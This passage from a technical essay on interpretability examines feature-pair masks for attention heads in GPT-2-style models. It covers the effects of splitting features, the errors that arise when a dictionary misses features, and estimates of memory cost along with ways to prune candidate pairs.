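Splitting can also make the interaction disappear from the list. Suppose the original pair occurs in 9 per cent of token pairs and each of its nine replacements in 1 per cent. The earlier formula for a mask trained on the squared error in the score gives the penalty an effective strength of $\lambda/(pg^2)$, where $p$ is the pair's frequency and $g$ its contribution. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $g = 3$, splitting raises the effective strength from 0.12 to 1.11. With an L0.5 penalty, the mask keeps the original pair but drops all nine replacements. A finer dictionary can therefore make the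 same interaction look more complicated or absent, depending on the penalty.

Some splits are informative. If titles interact only with surnames, separating the versions reveals a rule that wasn't visible in the broader pair. Projecting the features through a head's query or key weights, then merging those that point in nearly the same direction, can help distinguish informative splits from redundant ones. Luger and colleagues compared projected features this way. In the head that processes years, the features closest to a year feature were all about years, so merging them would lose little. In the answer-selection head, the closest features came from different contexts, and a merged group would need a much broader label. Since the projection differs between heads, features have to be merged separately for each one.

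### When the dictionary misses something

If a dictionary has no feature for something that a head uses, no feature pair can represent it. If the missing feature adds 2 to a key's score, for example, the mask can either leave out this contribution or approximate it with other features that tend to occur on the same tokens. The approximation would put a misleading pair on the list.

Training a different dictionary may not help. He et al. compared Lorsa's errors with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention layers. Both had larger errors in the same layers and on the same tokens, and their errors tended to point in similar directions. They suggest that both methods may miss very rare features, or parts of the representation that are dense or nonlinear.

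The best available way to handle what the retained pairs leave unexplained is to keep the error as a separate term, as Kamath and colleagues do when they expand a score. Researchers could report a mask the same way, along with the unexplained part of each head's score, though this wouldn't identify what is missing.

### The size of the feature map

The GPT-2 mask starts with a multiplier for every possible entry, which becomes impractical for large dictionaries. With 16,384 features on each side and 32 heads, one layer has 16,384 × 16,384 × 32, or about 8.6 billion, entries. At four bytes per number, the map and the mask take 34 gigabytes each. Training also stores a gradient and, with the Adam optimiser, two running averages for every multiplier. The total is about 172 gigabytes for one layer, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for the GPT-2 small map. Doubling both dictionaries would quadruple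 the memory needed.

The map doesn't have to be stored, because each entry is the dot product of two short vectors. Liu and Deng define a separate table for each head, and a program can compute each one when needed and then discard it. With 128 dimensions per head, the vectors for all 32 heads contain about 134 million numbers, 1/64 of the number of entries in the map. The obstacle is storing the multipliers, because each one is trained separately and can't be recomputed.

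A mask could initially include only pairs that occur together in the right order. The penalty pushes the multipliers of all other pairs towards zero anyway, so leaving those pairs out would lose nothing on the training text.

However, this rule may remove few pairs. If 20 of 16,384 features are active on each side, the average feature is active on about 0.12 per cent of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 token links per head, so two average features that fire independently would occur together about 0.75 times per text. Over a few dozen texts, almost every such pair would occur at least once. Real features cluster by topic and many are rare, so the rule would remove more pairs than this estimate suggests, but probably fewer as the training text grew.

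A stricter rule would keep only pairs that sometimes contribute noticeably to a score. One could rank the active pairs on each of many prompts, combine the strongest into one list, and train a mask on that list. With 10 million candidates, the mask would have fewer multipliers than the one for GPT-2 small. But this could exclude weak pairs that matter only in combination, and rare pairs that aren't active on any of the chosen prompts.

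No one seems to have published a test of a mask restricted to co-occurring pairs. GPT-2 small would be a good model to try it on, because training the full mask is feasible there. Researchers could train one mask on all the pairs and another on the shorter list, then compare their errors on new text and check which rare pairs the shorter list excluded.
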